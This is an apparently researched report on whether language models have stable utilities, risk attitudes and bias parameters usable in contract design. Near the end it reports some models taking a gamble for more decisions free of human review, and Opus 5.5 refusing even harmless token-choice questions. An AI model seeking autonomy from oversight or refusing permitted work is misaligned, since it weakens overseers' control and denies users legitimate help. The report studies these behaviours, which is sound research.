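A principal often needs to know the size of a bias's effect on behavior as well as its direction. In *Bounded Rationality in Principal‐Agent Relationships*, Erlei and Schenk-Mathes (2012) ran six versions of a standard moral hazard experiment, all with the same predicted equilibrium. Participants' behavior was inconsistent with the theory in every version and period. It also differed between versions at first, though most of this difference disappeared by the end.

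Quantal response, in which people choose better actions more often but not always, came much closer to what participants did. Some improvement is expected because its precision parameter can be adjusted to fit the data, but the model also reproduced the pattern of how often participants chose each strategy. The most profitable contract offers under the model were close to those that Erlei and Schenk-Mathes calculated from a statistical analysis of actual behavior, so a principal could have used it to choose good terms.

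Erlei (2017) reports that quantal response could not explain the offers of some participants who acted as principals. They seemed to choose terms simply because those terms stood out. Adding a concern for other people's payoffs did not improve the model's fit. So a model that predicts how agents respond to a contract may fail to predict which contracts principals offer, and the usual assumption that the principal is fully rational can also be wrong.

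### How stable β and λ are

These experiments don't support a single β for each person that applies to every kind of reward. In an online experiment by Cerrone (2026), β was estimated at 0.70 to 0.79 for effort but 0.95 to 1.09 for money. In the choices about money, about as many participants were biased toward the future as toward the present. In Mysore, workers' choices between small cash payments at different dates did not predict well who would set targets or work harder near payday. Those choices involved 20 to 110 rupees, while the workers earned about 170 a day, so the stakes differed as well as the type of reward.

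Whether an experiment finds present bias can depend on how soon same-day payments arrive. *How Soon is Now* describes an experiment in Kenya in which 494 participants received payments by mobile phone. Estimates of β were between 0.90 and 0.92 when same-day payments arrived immediately after the session, but the researchers found no present bias when the payments arrived at the close of the business day. A principal's estimate of β would therefore depend on whether "now" means this minute or today.

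Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work. Present bias was far greater when workers knew for certain that their choice would take effect. Experimenters often carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random, so their estimates may understate the bias in a job where every choice takes effect.

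People's preferences also depend on how they feel when asked. Augenblick and Rabin found that participants wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks in the future if they had just finished some work. A fixed β cannot produce this effect, because it changes only the weight of the present relative to the future.

People's awareness of their bias seems to vary even more. Augenblick and Rabin's participants foresaw only 9–18% of their present bias, according to an abstract of the study on Rabin's website. With a β of 0.83, they would have predicted a β of about 0.97 to 0.98. Cerrone's participants foresaw much more of their bias. They predicted that they would do 10% fewer tasks than they would have planned in advance, and they did 14% fewer. An exploitative lender could profit from either group, since both underestimated their bias.

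The evidence for stability is better over months. The payday effect in Mysore did not change as workers gained experience, although the workers most affected by paydays became relatively more likely to set targets. Many of them may have had the same bias but understood it better. *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (Meier and Sprenger, 2015) followed about 1,400 people over two years. Average choices and discount parameters hardly changed, though some individuals' choices did.

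Preferences can change more deeply over a longer period. *Preference-Driven Contract Design* (Weikl, 2026) reviews studies that use school reforms and admission lotteries to separate the effects of education from existing differences between people who get more of it and people who get less. One study found that additional schooling made people less averse to risk, and another found that it made them more patient.

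The evidence on λ is somewhat encouraging. In the experiment in Ghana and the one by Tontrup and Sprigman, a measure of loss aversion from one task helped predict behavior in another. But this shows only that more loss-averse people tend to respond more strongly. The same λ may not describe a person's choices in both tasks, and neither experiment followed people for months.

In the laboratory, researchers can control rewards, dates and information closely enough to estimate β or λ, but the estimate depends on the model's formula and may not apply elsewhere. Field trials show how a contract changes behavior in a real job, but several combinations of preferences and beliefs can often explain the change. The most convincing evidence for a lasting trait comes from studies like Kaur and colleagues', which follow the same people for months and use one behavior to predict another.

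A language model should not have to meet a stricter standard of consistency than people do. If its β is 0.95 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, its β varies about as much as the human averages do. A fair comparison would give people and models the same choices, repeat them with different wordings and rewards, and check whether parameters estimated from some of the answers predict the rest.

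## Choice tests: does one utility function fit a language model?

Researchers have asked language models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and fitted utility functions to the answers. The fit is often very good. A principal also needs to know whether the fitted utilities predict other kinds of choices and whether they affect how the model does its work.

### What a good fit has to show

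Any behavior fits some utility function if utility can depend on the agent's whole history. One such function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of situations and actions the agent went through and 0 to every other sequence. The agent maximized this function even if he acted at random. A principal can't use it because she can write it down only after he has acted.

A useful model of choice has to predict new choices and rule out others that the agent could have made. Drew Fudenberg, one of the economists behind the dual-self model, has worked with various co-authors on a measure for each requirement. The measure of prediction is called completeness, though it has nothing to do with the axiom of that name:

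completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − smallest possible error)

Even the best possible predictor will make some errors if the agent sometimes answers the same question differently. Suppose guessing gets 50% of choices wrong, a fitted utility function gets 6% wrong, and the best possible predictor gets 2% wrong. Completeness is then (50 − 6)/(50 − 2), or about 92%.

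The other measure is restrictiveness. The researcher generates artificial choices at random, fits the model to them, and divides the model's average error by that of the naive guess. A ratio near 0 means the model can fit almost anything, so its success with real choices is weak evidence for it. A ratio near 1 means the model rules out most of the choices the agent might have made.

A ranking is more restrictive the more options it covers. With three options, there are eight possible sets of answers to the three pairwise questions, and six of them fit some ranking. With ten options, only about one set in ten million does. A ranking that fits choices among hundreds of outcomes has therefore passed a demanding test. But it assigns each outcome its own utility, so it implies nothing about outcomes outside the test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise this objection in *Incoherent Values?*,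 noting that philosophers often regard such representations as easy to obtain and arguing that the real test is whether an agent's values generalize to new cases.

### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

The best-known evidence for coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

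They then assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Like quantal response, the formula allows for some inconsistency.

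A single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. As models grew, the utility of a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its prizes, even when the model had to estimate the odds itself, such as the odds of an election result. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

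The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels and different question wordings. They also changed little when the question came after long, unrelated programming work. But none of these variations described the same outcome as a gain in one version and a loss in another, as Tversky and Kahneman did with survival and death rates.

The basic result has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and four sets of outcomes. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used for fitting. The lowest figure for any combination of model and set was 88.9%.

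Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used a more restrictive model of choice. They asked language models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They fitted one weight per attribute, plus a constant for any tendency to choose option A, to all of a language model's choices in a domain. For example, if efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, then 73% of the time the language model should choose a drug that is one level better on efficacy and one level worse on safety than the other.

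Weights fitted to 400 problems predicted 80.4% of choices in 100 new ones. This is less than 94.4%, but the method has far fewer parameters and applies to combinations of ratings that the model has never been given. Accuracy ranged from about 65% for one model to 89% for another.

When Freedman and Toni asked a model which attribute had mattered most, its answer matched the one implied by the weights only 61% of the time. Gu, Wang and Han also found in *Alignment Revisited* (2025) that models often state a general principle and then choose against it in a specific case. Some of their cases changed the facts as well as the setting, so not every such choice is inconsistent. Still, a principal would learn more about such an agent by offering it choices than by asking what it values.

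### Portfolios, option order and irrelevant alternatives

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model answered with a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. The network computes a raw score for every candidate token and selects one using the quantal response formula, with the scores as payoffs and a setting called temperature determining the precision. Every language model that works this way is a quantal response agent by construction within a single prompt, so testing whether it has stable preferences requires comparing its choices across several prompts.

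The twelve models' choices were consistent with a single utility function in some respects. The models always gave a higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, which Buchanan and Foster call monotonicity. They also passed every test of continuity, meaning that as a portfolio gradually improved from worse than a reference portfolio to better, each model was at some point indifferent between the two. For transitivity, eleven models scored above 0.95 out of 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

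But how the options were presented mattered too. When options A and B were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models almost always picked the same label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is harmless, since both answers lead to the same investment. They averaged over both orders of the options before running most of their other tests.

In every model, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others on return and risk changed the odds between those two. The lowest score on this test, 0.122 for Gemma 4, corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, and the highest, 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1, to a change of about 17%. Under quantal response with fixed payoffs and fixed precision, the odds should not change, so these results are evidence against it. They don't show whether the payoffs or the precision changed, because Buchanan and Foster assume that precision is the same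 for every menu.

They conclude that the models' ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, so the instability affects choices only when a model is close to indifferent. But contracts often leave the agent close to indifferent. At the optimal bonus of 3 in the opening example, high and moderate effort were worth the same to him. Suppose he has the precision of 20 used earlier and the principal wants high effort at least 90% of the time. If the odds are stable, a bonus of 3.33 is enough. If an irrelevant detail can reduce the odds 15-fold, she has to start with odds of about 140 to 1, which requires a bonus of 3.74.

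The models in this experiment answered without writing out any reasoning. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models complied better with the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence when they reasoned first. They argue that models without reasoning violate these axioms too often to be used as economic agents. This is a harsher conclusion than Buchanan and Foster's results suggest, but the two studies used different tests, so the disagreement may be partly about which tests matter.

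### Installing a risk attitude

All twelve models were averse to risk, and Buchanan and Foster then tried to give one of them a different attitude. They valued a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s at

m − b(s² + m²)

where b measures risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 40% and another returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. An agent with b = 0.0001 values them at 9.8 and 5.0 and takes the riskier one. An agent with b = 0.0045 values them at 2.4 and 4.4 and takes the safer one.

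The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.1 toward each of these values of b. For each training menu, they calculated the odds that an agent with the target b would choose each of the two portfolios, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its odds closer to those. On new menus, the estimates of b were 0.000087 and 0.00456, compared with about 0.009 before training. Both estimates miss their targets by several standard errors, although the paper describes the targets as within the margin of error. The misses are too small to matter for most choices.

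Fine-tuning had mixed effects on coherence. Both fine-tuned versions treated identical portfolios almost equally, scoring at least 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the original. On the test with an irrelevant third portfolio, the original scored 0.92, the nearly risk-neutral version scored 0.95, and the more risk-averse version scored 0.80.

A principal who hires a person has to write the contract around that person's attitude to risk, but a developer can apparently change a model's attitude, at least for immediate choices between portfolios. Mazeika and colleagues changed broader preferences by training a small model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But training its answers to forced choices did not make those preferences a better guide to its open-ended answers. The share of open-ended questions in which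 it named its highest-utility option fell slightly, from 36.6% to 30.0%.

### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether preferences extend to new outcomes. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used another language model to write three better and three worse versions of each by varying one relevant feature. The resulting ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. People and a third model then checked the ladders, and 100 remained.

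The researchers compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a treatment to some other outcome, it should also prefer a better treatment to that outcome. Its rate of choosing the treatment should therefore never fall from one step of the ladder to the next. The table gives the percentage of ladder comparisons in which the rate never fell.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
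|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The mid-sized model did best both with and without reasoning, so coherence did not simply increase with scale as it had in *Utility Engineering*.

These figures are much lower than a 94.4% success rate in predicting choices, but they come from a much stricter test, in which a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 95% chance of going the right way, only 74% of comparisons would pass, which is GPT-5.4 Mini's score with reasoning. GPT-5.4 Nano's 25.3% corresponds to about 80% per step. A model can therefore be fairly predictable from one choice to the next and still often fail this test.

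The test also takes the order of the seven versions as given. A model that consistently preferred a version ranked lower on the ladder would fail even if its preferences were coherent. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this risk by removing ladders that the checking model ranked differently. Even so, a principal who wants to improve an offer faces a serious problem, because the agent may sometimes switch to the alternative when she raises the quality of a reward it already prefers.

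### Moral rankings and the effect of averaging

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a ranking among moral values, where a wrong choice could do more damage. They showed five models pairs of short stories in which someone violated a moral principle, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others, and asked which violation was worse. Each model made twelve sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two story orders. None reasoned before answering.

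The researchers applied three tests to each of the 60 sets:

- One ranking had to match the more likely answer for every pair of principles. Thirty-six sets passed.
- The model also had to follow that ranking at least 90% of the time for each pair. Eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- Alternatively, the probabilities had to be consistent with a model that switches at random between several rankings. Thirteen sets passed.

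Even the 36 sets are far more than chance would produce. With seven principles, random answers would fit a ranking only about once in 400 sets. The models' answers have some structure, but it depends heavily on the order of the stories. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, it moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least serious.

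When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

| Order of presentation | Chooses a over b | Chooses b over c | Chooses a over c | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Reversed | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle in the other direction |
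| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | Ranking: a, b, c |

This example bears on *Utility Engineering*, which averages over both orders of the options before fitting utilities. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model with no preference must still respond and may always answer "A", in which case averaging correctly turns its answers into an even split. They show that averaging makes the utilities fit better, but an averaging artifact could improve the fit too. Their explanation works well for Buchanan and Foster's identical portfolios, where indifference is the right response, but less well for a violation that moves from one end of a ranking almost to the other.

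The averaged ranking may not matter to a principal anyway, because she presents the contract in one particular order and the agent responds to that version.

Wasson and colleagues cite research that found people's moral judgments to be transitive under suitable models, but they note that human choices can reverse with framing and order. Researchers can read a language model's choice probabilities from a single question, but they can estimate a person's only by pooling repeated answers, which may hide some of the person's inconsistency.

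### From preferences to effort

In all of these experiments, a model makes choices, but an incentive constraint concerns what the agent does after accepting the terms. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with the utilities they had fitted. They asked each of the seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that were identical except for that outcome. One prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third.

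Three language models judged the resulting texts without seeing the promised outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). It did not win significantly more than half in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Promising a preferred outcome also did not produce better work than promising no outcome.

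Other changes to the prompt did make a difference.

| Change to the prompt | Win rate of the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to perform well because the competition matters | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funding for a harmful cause instead of no sponsor | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to do better and the judges could detect the improvement. The appeal also changed measurable features of the text; for example, failure reports became about 66 words longer.

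In the opening example, high effort is worthwhile for the agent only if the bonus is worth at least 3 to him. Suppose his choices show that one reward is worth 5 to him and another 1. With the standard model, the principal can predict that he will work hard for the first reward and not at all for the second. The language models Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked the rewards just as clearly but did equally good work for both. A principal might still be able to use the fitted utilities to predict which of two offers a model would pick, as the participation constraint requires, but she can't use them in the incentive constraint to predict its effort.

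The standard model also doesn't easily explain the effect of the appeal for effort. The appeal doesn't add to the reward or make the work easier, so under that model it should matter only if it gives the agent new information about the stakes. A simpler explanation is that the language models treated it as an instruction, which developers train them to follow.

A model with a coherent utility function might still have ignored the promised outcomes if it saw little connection between its effort and its chance of winning, or did not believe in the sponsor. The models did weaker work for harmful causes, which suggests that they did not simply ignore the promise. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, so the drop in quality could be a trained reaction to harmful content.

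Preferences may also influence some behaviors more than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice and refusing requests are choices between options, much like the answers researchers use to estimate utilities.

The result covers short writing tasks in which more effort had no stated downside for the model. It does not show what would happen if extra work used up a limited budget, or if the model had been trained to respond to stated payments, as the agent in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* was.

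## Bias parameters measured in language models

A principal can't use the utilities in the previous section to predict a language model's choices about new outcomes. She could use a parameter such as λ, but only if its value stays the same when she rewrites the prompt.

### How researchers measure the parameters

Researchers usually estimate λ by offering coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered flips that win $6 on tails and lose between $2 and $7 on heads. If a model accepts a loss of $4 but refuses a loss of $5, its λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and Yechiam and Tarabeih use the midpoint, 1.35. In this section, λ therefore means the dollars of gain needed to offset one dollar of loss, which differs from the λ in Kőszegi's formula.

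The estimate is coarse. An agent that maximizes expected value accepts a flip that risks a $5 loss, refuses one that risks $7 and is indifferent at $6, where the flip is fair. It scores 1.10 if it refuses the fair flip and 0.93 if it accepts, so scores from 0.93 to 1.10 are not evidence of loss aversion or its opposite.

The gambles also have to mix gains with losses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that when every outcome is a loss, researchers can't separate λ from the precision of the agent's choices. Doubling λ and halving the precision would leave the probability of choosing each option unchanged.

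Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured risk attitude in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* by offering models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 "tokens" (an invented currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which a model switches away from the gamble. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie would choose the gamble over 9 tokens but take a sure 10, so its certainty equivalent is about 9.5. A lower figure indicates risk aversion.

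Mikaelson and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. Perturbation stability is the largest difference in the certainty equivalent between versions of the prompt that should be equivalent, such as "5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance". Despite the names, a larger number means less stability on both measures. They reserve "consistency" for whether the risk attitude stays the same when the stakes, the beneficiary or the subject changes.

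*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured impatience with a questionnaire of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. In the usual formula, an amount A that arrives after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, so a larger k means more impatience. The human comparison group had a k of 0.013, at which $100 in 30 days is worth $72 today.

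### A λ that follows the prompt

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, tested whether describing an investor at the start of the prompt could change λ. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of which date from 2024. λ was 1.12 when the profile described an analytical investor who decides by expected value. It rose to 3.00, above the human benchmark of 2.25, when the profile described an investor who wants to protect capital and finds losses particularly painful. At these values, the models would accept a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could win at least about $112 with the first profile or $300 with the second.

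The "rational" profile also tells the model how to decide, so 1.12 is not a neutral baseline. Both values depend on the prompt as well as the model.

Yee and Koh regard this as an advantage because it lets researchers adjust λ. They argue that the profiles do more than evoke a stereotype of a timid investor. Simulated investors with a higher λ in gambles were also more inclined to sell winning assets and keep losing ones (correlation 0.42), as theories of loss aversion predict. But this correlation pools all the profiles, so the loss-averse profile could have produced it by raising both measures. The sizes of the effects also don't match, since the profile pushed λ a third above the human benchmark while the tendency to sell winners stayed 87% below its benchmark.

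Yee and Koh found that their estimates varied little when they repeated the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7 or below, but were much noisier at 1.0. A principal who tested only one profile could therefore have obtained a precise estimate of λ that was useless for the other, and repeating the prompt would not have revealed the problem.

A model's measured loss aversion may change even without a profile. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, about an invented experiment in which people were either loss-averse or gain-seeking. In another test, they showed the models the abstract of a real meta-analysis of loss aversion. The table gives the λ they then measured.

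| Text shown to the model | λ of GPT-4o | λ of Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Experiment with 43 loss-averse people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Experiment with 10,583 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Experiment with 43 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

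The models followed the small experiment about as closely as the large one. They also copied loss aversion from an abstract that presents it as a bias. However, the results with abstracts are the weaker evidence, because the prompt with the abstract told the models to answer using only the information provided, which is close to telling them to imitate the paper. Without a paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a very minor loss-aversion bias, but an expected-value maximizer that refuses fair flips would score about the same.

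The language of the prompt can also affect a model's choices. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to answer lottery questions as residents of four cities. For Nanjing and Hong Kong, the models' choices were further from real residents' choices when the prompt was in Chinese than in English.

### The cost of designing for the wrong λ

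The gap between 1.12 and 3.00 is large enough to ruin a contract. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with high effort, which costs it 4, and 40% of the time with low effort, which costs it nothing. Success is worth 30 to the principal. The contract pays the agent g for success and charges it p for failure. As in the coin flips, the agent gives the loss λ times its face value. Its best alternative is worth 0, so the constraints are

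- participation: 0.8g − 0.2λp − 4 ≥ 0;
- incentive: 0.4(g + λp) ≥ 4.

The cheapest contract that meets both has g = 6 and p = 4/λ, because a more loss-averse agent needs a smaller penalty to motivate it.

| Contract | Reward for success | Penalty for failure | Profit if λ is 1.12 | Profit if λ is 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for λ = 1.12 | 6 | 3.57 | 19.9 | 0 (agent refuses) |
| Best for λ = 3.00 | 6 | 1.33 | 10.4 (agent shirks) | 19.5 |
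| Cheapest that works for both | 7.01 | 2.67 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| No penalty | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If λ is higher than the principal expected, the agent turns down the job. If λ is lower, the agent takes the job but makes little effort, because the penalty no longer deters it enough. When each λ occurs on half of the prompts, the first contract earns the principal about 10 on average and the second about 15.

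The principal can do much better if she doesn't rely on a precise value of λ. The third contract earns her at most 1 less than she would earn if she knew λ exactly, but she has to know the range of λ. At λ = 1, the agent would shirk under this contract as well. If the contract has no penalty, λ doesn't matter, but her profit is 3 to 4 lower.

A principal who writes the whole prompt could instead include the "rational" profile and offer the first contract. This is less safe if users or documents add text to the prompt, because a report about how other people behaved was enough to change λ in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment. The calculation also assumes that the λ measured in choices governs effort, and she has reason to doubt this, given the results of Zhou and Ackerman's essay competition.

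### Patience, deadlines and option order

Every model looked more patient than people on the questionnaire. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated the discount rate k at 0.0025 for a small model, Qwen3-4B, and at 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude. At a k of 0.0025, $100 in 30 days is worth $93 today.

They then kept the immediate sum fixed and varied the later one to find where the two Qwen3 models switched between them. For Qwen3-4B, the average k implied by these switching points was 0.076, about 30 times its questionnaire estimate. The median was 0.018, so a few extreme answers account for much of the difference, but even the median is above the human figure. No single k can describe either model. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions when it answered directly and on only 10 when it reasoned first. On one question where it did not switch, it preferred $31 today to $620 a week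 later. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, which switched on 8 questions when it answered directly and on 12 when it reasoned first.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models 960 prompts each, asking them to choose between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. The prompts varied the larger sum, the order and labels of the options, the framing, and the deadline for results. When the deadline is one to five years away, only the six-month option pays out in time, so choosing it reflects comprehension of the prompt rather than impatience.

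The next table shows how often three of the models gave the same answer when the two options swapped places.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 year | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 98% | 73% |

With deadlines of one to five years, the small Qwen model almost always picked whichever option was presented first, so in about half of cases it chose the one that could not pay out before the deadline. Its preference looked fairly stable in tests without a deadline. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose the option that pays out in time in at least 95% of cases.

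Changing the labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y" made little difference to most models at deadlines of six months or ten years, but it changed more answers at deadlines in between for several model families. Changes in framing, such as presenting the decision as a household's or a committee's or stressing long-term thinking, moved some models' share of long-term choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others.

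GPT-5.4 was least stable when the deadline was 50 years away. Both options then pay out before the deadline, so the deadline no longer determines the choice, which depends instead on the trade-off between the larger sum and the wait.

Neither test can reveal a model's β, because the questionnaire always offers the smaller sum today and the investment test never does.

### Newer models are steadier and closer to risk-neutral

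A Rethink Priorities study by Mikaelson and colleagues found a trend that runs against much of this evidence. They tested OpenAI models from five generations on the 20-token gamble. Among the full-sized models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is almost exactly risk-neutral. The models also became more stable from one generation to the next, with a few exceptions among the smaller ones.

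For four models from 2026, the researchers tried many more variations, including 37 ways of rewriting the prompt and 31 additional sentences, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer. The figures below are in tokens, for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. The figures for rewritten prompts and added sentences exclude the most variable fifth of the results.

| What changes | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
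|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.31 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.86 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| An added sentence | 0.91 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers shown together or separately | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format of the answer | 0.43 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Three of the four models are almost perfectly stable, and Anthropic's Opus 5 is by far the least stable. One sentence in the paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable, which contradicts the paper's own definition.

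Other work on recent models also puts λ close to 1. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between coin flips and sure amounts of up to £12. Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Tak and colleagues estimated a λ of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before answering. For several models that don't, the fitted formula implied that a larger possible loss made the model more willing to gamble, so a λ calculated from that fit has no useful meaning.

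These results, a λ near 1 and a certainty equivalent near the expected value, match the risk-neutral agent of the standard model, so a principal may not need a behavioral model to predict such choices.

### Stakes, beneficiaries and stories

Models whose attitude to risk was stable under rewording could still become more risk-averse as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, and raised that value from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the expected value for certainty at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% at $10 million.

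Sonnet 5 would accept a sure $7.6 million in place of a gamble worth $10 million, whereas its choices at $10 suggest that it would demand $9 million. Constant relative risk aversion, the usual one-parameter formula and the one Song and colleagues fitted to their models, cannot describe this difference because it assumes that an agent gives up the same percentage of a gamble's value at every scale. On these gambles, giving up 5% implies a coefficient of about 0.4, and giving up 15% implies about 1.1.

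In the next test, five of the nine models chose differently depending on the beneficiary. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble was 9.10 when it chose for itself, 9.48 when it chose for another AI system and 7.98 when it chose for a person. Kimi K3's figures, in the same order, were 9.60, 9.18 and 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in all three cases. People are usually risk-averse, so they may want a model to be more cautious when it chooses for them.

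Mikaelson and colleagues also made the tokens determine something else, such as money for a person or computing power for an AI system. This produced 20 reliable changes, 18 of them toward caution.

The researchers tested whether a situation changes a model's attitude by comparing its responses to bare numbers with its choices in 21 situations. Eight of these used the token gamble, and 13 told a realistic story, such as one about a pension fund or a new crop variety. The situation made a clear difference in 10 cases for GPT-4o, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their newer counterparts, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each showed a clear difference in at most one case, the pension fund.

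Not every model follows this trend. When gambles are presented as bare numbers, Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 are more risk-averse than their predecessors and respond more to a gamble's size and spread. Opus 5 became more cautious in 9 of the 13 stories, especially when its own autonomy, influence, energy or computing power was at stake.

In one of these stories, an AI system can choose a framework that lets it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review. The alternative is a gamble with an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the certain 14 and wrote that oversight catches errors it might not notice itself. When the certain option was 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it.

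Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 refused so many of the questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every question in which it had to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no further consequence. On the question about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. Whether it considered a principal's offer would therefore depend on which option she described first.

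### What the measurements may reflect

Models may imitate the people they have read about. Yechiam and Tarabeih's results fit this explanation and show how shallow the imitation can be. In another of their experiments, people chose 28 units of one currency over 26 units of another. The units were equal in value, so the choice didn't indicate which currency people liked, but the models still favored the one people had chosen.

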